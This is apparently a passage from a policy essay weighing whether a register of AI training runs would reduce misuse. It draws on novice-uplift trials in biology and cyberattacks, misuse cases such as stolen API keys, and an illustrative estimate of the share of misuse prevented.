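In 2025, AI already gave novices a lot of help with work that needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 57 novices given difficult biology problems, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the people using them. The AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

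Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested the planning of whole attacks in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, some using an unreleased frontier model and others using only public tools. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

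Only the radiological plans crossed the study's threshold. The more sceptical group of experts put the average chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6%, even with the model's help. The developer added training and filters to address the radiological problem, and a retest found that the model no longer crossed the threshold. The radiological result also strengthens the case for requiring every seller of radioactive material to call the regulator before a sale, since that check works whichever model the buyer used.

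The newest of these trials compared Reflection AI's Beam with Kimi K3, an open model that anyone could already download. Before releasing Beam in November 2026, the company had 20 people plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from one of the two models. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to produce a statistically significant result. Reflection AI treated it as one piece of evidence and rated Beam's added risk as limited.

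Comparing a new model with those already available makes sense for a single release, but the baseline rises as more capable models come out. If ten successive models each gave an attacker 10% more help than the last, the tenth would give 2.6 times as much as the model that preceded all ten (1.1^10), even though no single release looked alarming. A register that kept every developer's test results could let officials compare new models with a fixed baseline.

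#### Cyberattacks

There is less controlled evidence on cyberattacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the AI Security Institute, aimed to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. In the study, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

Any such measurement goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the length would have more than quadrupled since the trial ended, and newer models have exceeded the trend. The banned accounts are a better guide to current models, though they have no comparison group. Anthropic describes lone operators attacking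 many victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

#### What remains unknown

The models in the large laboratory trial were about a year and a half old by December 2026. Repeating the trial would be slow, since almost eight months passed between its start in June 2025 and the publication of its results. Developers can test a model much faster without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-6.2 predicted the results of experiments and carried out a simulated laboratory workflow. Such tests measure a model's knowledge, but not whether a novice could use it.

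Late-2026 models probably help novices more than the 2025 trial suggests, but nobody has measured how much more. There is also no known laboratory trial with trained biologists, who may be the first people able to use a model's advice for something catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' judgment that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. These forecasts are informed opinion, but they suggest that even a large gain in laboratory skill would not increase the risk of disaster proportionally.

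### How registration could lead to less misuse

**Conditions on safeguards and security** are the most promising route to reducing misuse. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to models that gave little help. A government can require such filters without a register. The EU does so, and a developer's duties there apply whether or not it has filed. Registration only makes the conditions easier to enforce, by giving officials a list of companies to inspect and a record of what each has promised.

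The conditions should address the misuse that developers see. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen API key for about three weeks, so a duty to detect stolen keys quickly would be useful. Another condition could require developers to look for resellers that serve hidden customers, since one reseller account in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen.

Customer checks could matter just as much, but a register of developers has almost no bearing on them. Under the US pathogen register, the FBI screens each person who will handle a listed agent, whereas New York's AI register will list perhaps a dozen companies and none of their users.

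Developers could reserve the riskiest biology and hacking abilities for people whose identity and workplace they have checked, without screening every chatbot user, which would be excessive. Anthropic concludes that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because its filters cannot reliably distinguish good intentions from bad in highly technical work. A law could require these checks of any company selling those abilities, whether or not it had registered a training run.

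Checks on users can also fail. Someone with a stolen key can pose as an approved customer, and an approved scientist can be the attacker, as the FBI concluded in the case of the anthrax letters.

A register would help only a little with **tracing after an incident**. If an attacker used a hosted model, the useful evidence would be in the developer's logs, and a registered emergency contact would save some time. If the attacker used a downloaded model, the register would identify the developer but not the user. A duty to keep logs would help more. In the chikungunya case, the platform used a service that did not retain its requests, which made the activity easier to hide.

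A register would not deter criminal users, because it does not make them more likely to be caught. It may deter a developer from neglecting security or hiding a bad test result, if a manager has to sign the filing and faces a penalty for lying. This requires a signed statement, but an ordinary safety report would work as well as a register.

**Warning defenders** depends most on what a register collects. Software makers and DNA suppliers need advance notice of an open-weight release to prepare for it. Release plans change, as with the invented Heron-2, so a single notification is not enough and entries need to be kept current. Developers can also give warning voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but the developer whose release worries defenders most may choose not to.

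### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows which part of the system deserves the most attention. All the inputs are invented, because nobody knows the real figures. Suppose that 60% of serious misuse involves models above the threshold, that 80% of those cases involve developers who comply, and that the conditions prevent 30% of the cases they reach. Then:

share of misuse prevented = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144, or about 14%

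| Change to the example | Share prevented |
|---|---|
| No change | 14% |
| Every developer complies | 18% |
| All serious misuse involves models above the threshold | 24% |
| Conditions prevent 60% of the cases they reach | 29% |
| Conditions prevent every case they reach | 48% |
| Half of the blocked users succeed with another model | 7% |

The effectiveness of the conditions matters most because it starts lowest and so has the most room to improve. Perfect compliance would add less than four percentage points. An office with a limited budget should spend more on testing safeguards than on tracking down the last missing registrations.

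The 30% is also an average of two very different situations. Suppose three-quarters of the cases that the conditions reach involve hosted models, where they prevent 38%, and one-quarter involve downloaded copies, where they prevent 6%. If downloaded copies rose to half of these cases, the average would fall to 22% and the overall result to about 11%. This shift is plausible, since open models are only months behind closed ones.

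The calculation probably overstates the register's effect. Some blocked users will switch to another model, and some developers would have taken the same precautions anyway. If half of the blocked users succeed elsewhere, and half of the remaining benefit would have happened without the register, the register's own contribution is less than 4%.

But the calculation also counts every serious case equally, even though one engineered pandemic could do more harm than thousands of data thefts. A register that prevented only a few cases could still be worthwhile if they included the worst ones. Conditions focused on pathogens and attacks on essential services would therefore be better than ones aimed at every kind of misuse.

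### Visibility or paperwork

Supporters of a register, including Hadfield and colleagues in 2023, argue that officials must know a model exists before they can test it, restrict it or prepare for it. The misuse cases involving hosted models give this argument little support. The models were on public sale, and Anthropic's staff found the abuse in the company's own records. The government lacked information about the users, which a register of training runs would not have provided.

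The argument is much stronger for models that nobody outside the company has seen. If officials first heard of Beam when its weights appeared, they could do little more than read the results of a 20-person trial the company designed. With a few months' notice, they could have run a larger trial or checked whether the model still made the mistakes that held novices back in 2025. They would probably not have had time to repeat the full laboratory trial, so they would have had to decide on weaker evidence.

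But Beam might not have been on the register. It has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. Even with four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, the total was probably below New York's threshold of 10^26. Yet Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the typical expert.

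A register would miss small open models, secret foreign ones and most specialised tools, and it could not control copies that people have already downloaded. Critics who say it would miss dangerous systems are therefore partly right. Their other objection, that it burdens developers who comply, is weak for the largest runs, where filing costs a tiny fraction of what the computing costs.

However, dangerous users often depend on compliant companies. The activist, the rocket builders and the virologists all used a model from a large American developer that a government can inspect and fine. Rules for such developers can make misuse harder even though the users will never register. The complaint is most convincing against a register that collects only names, addresses and owners, which would not have changed the outcome in any of these cases.
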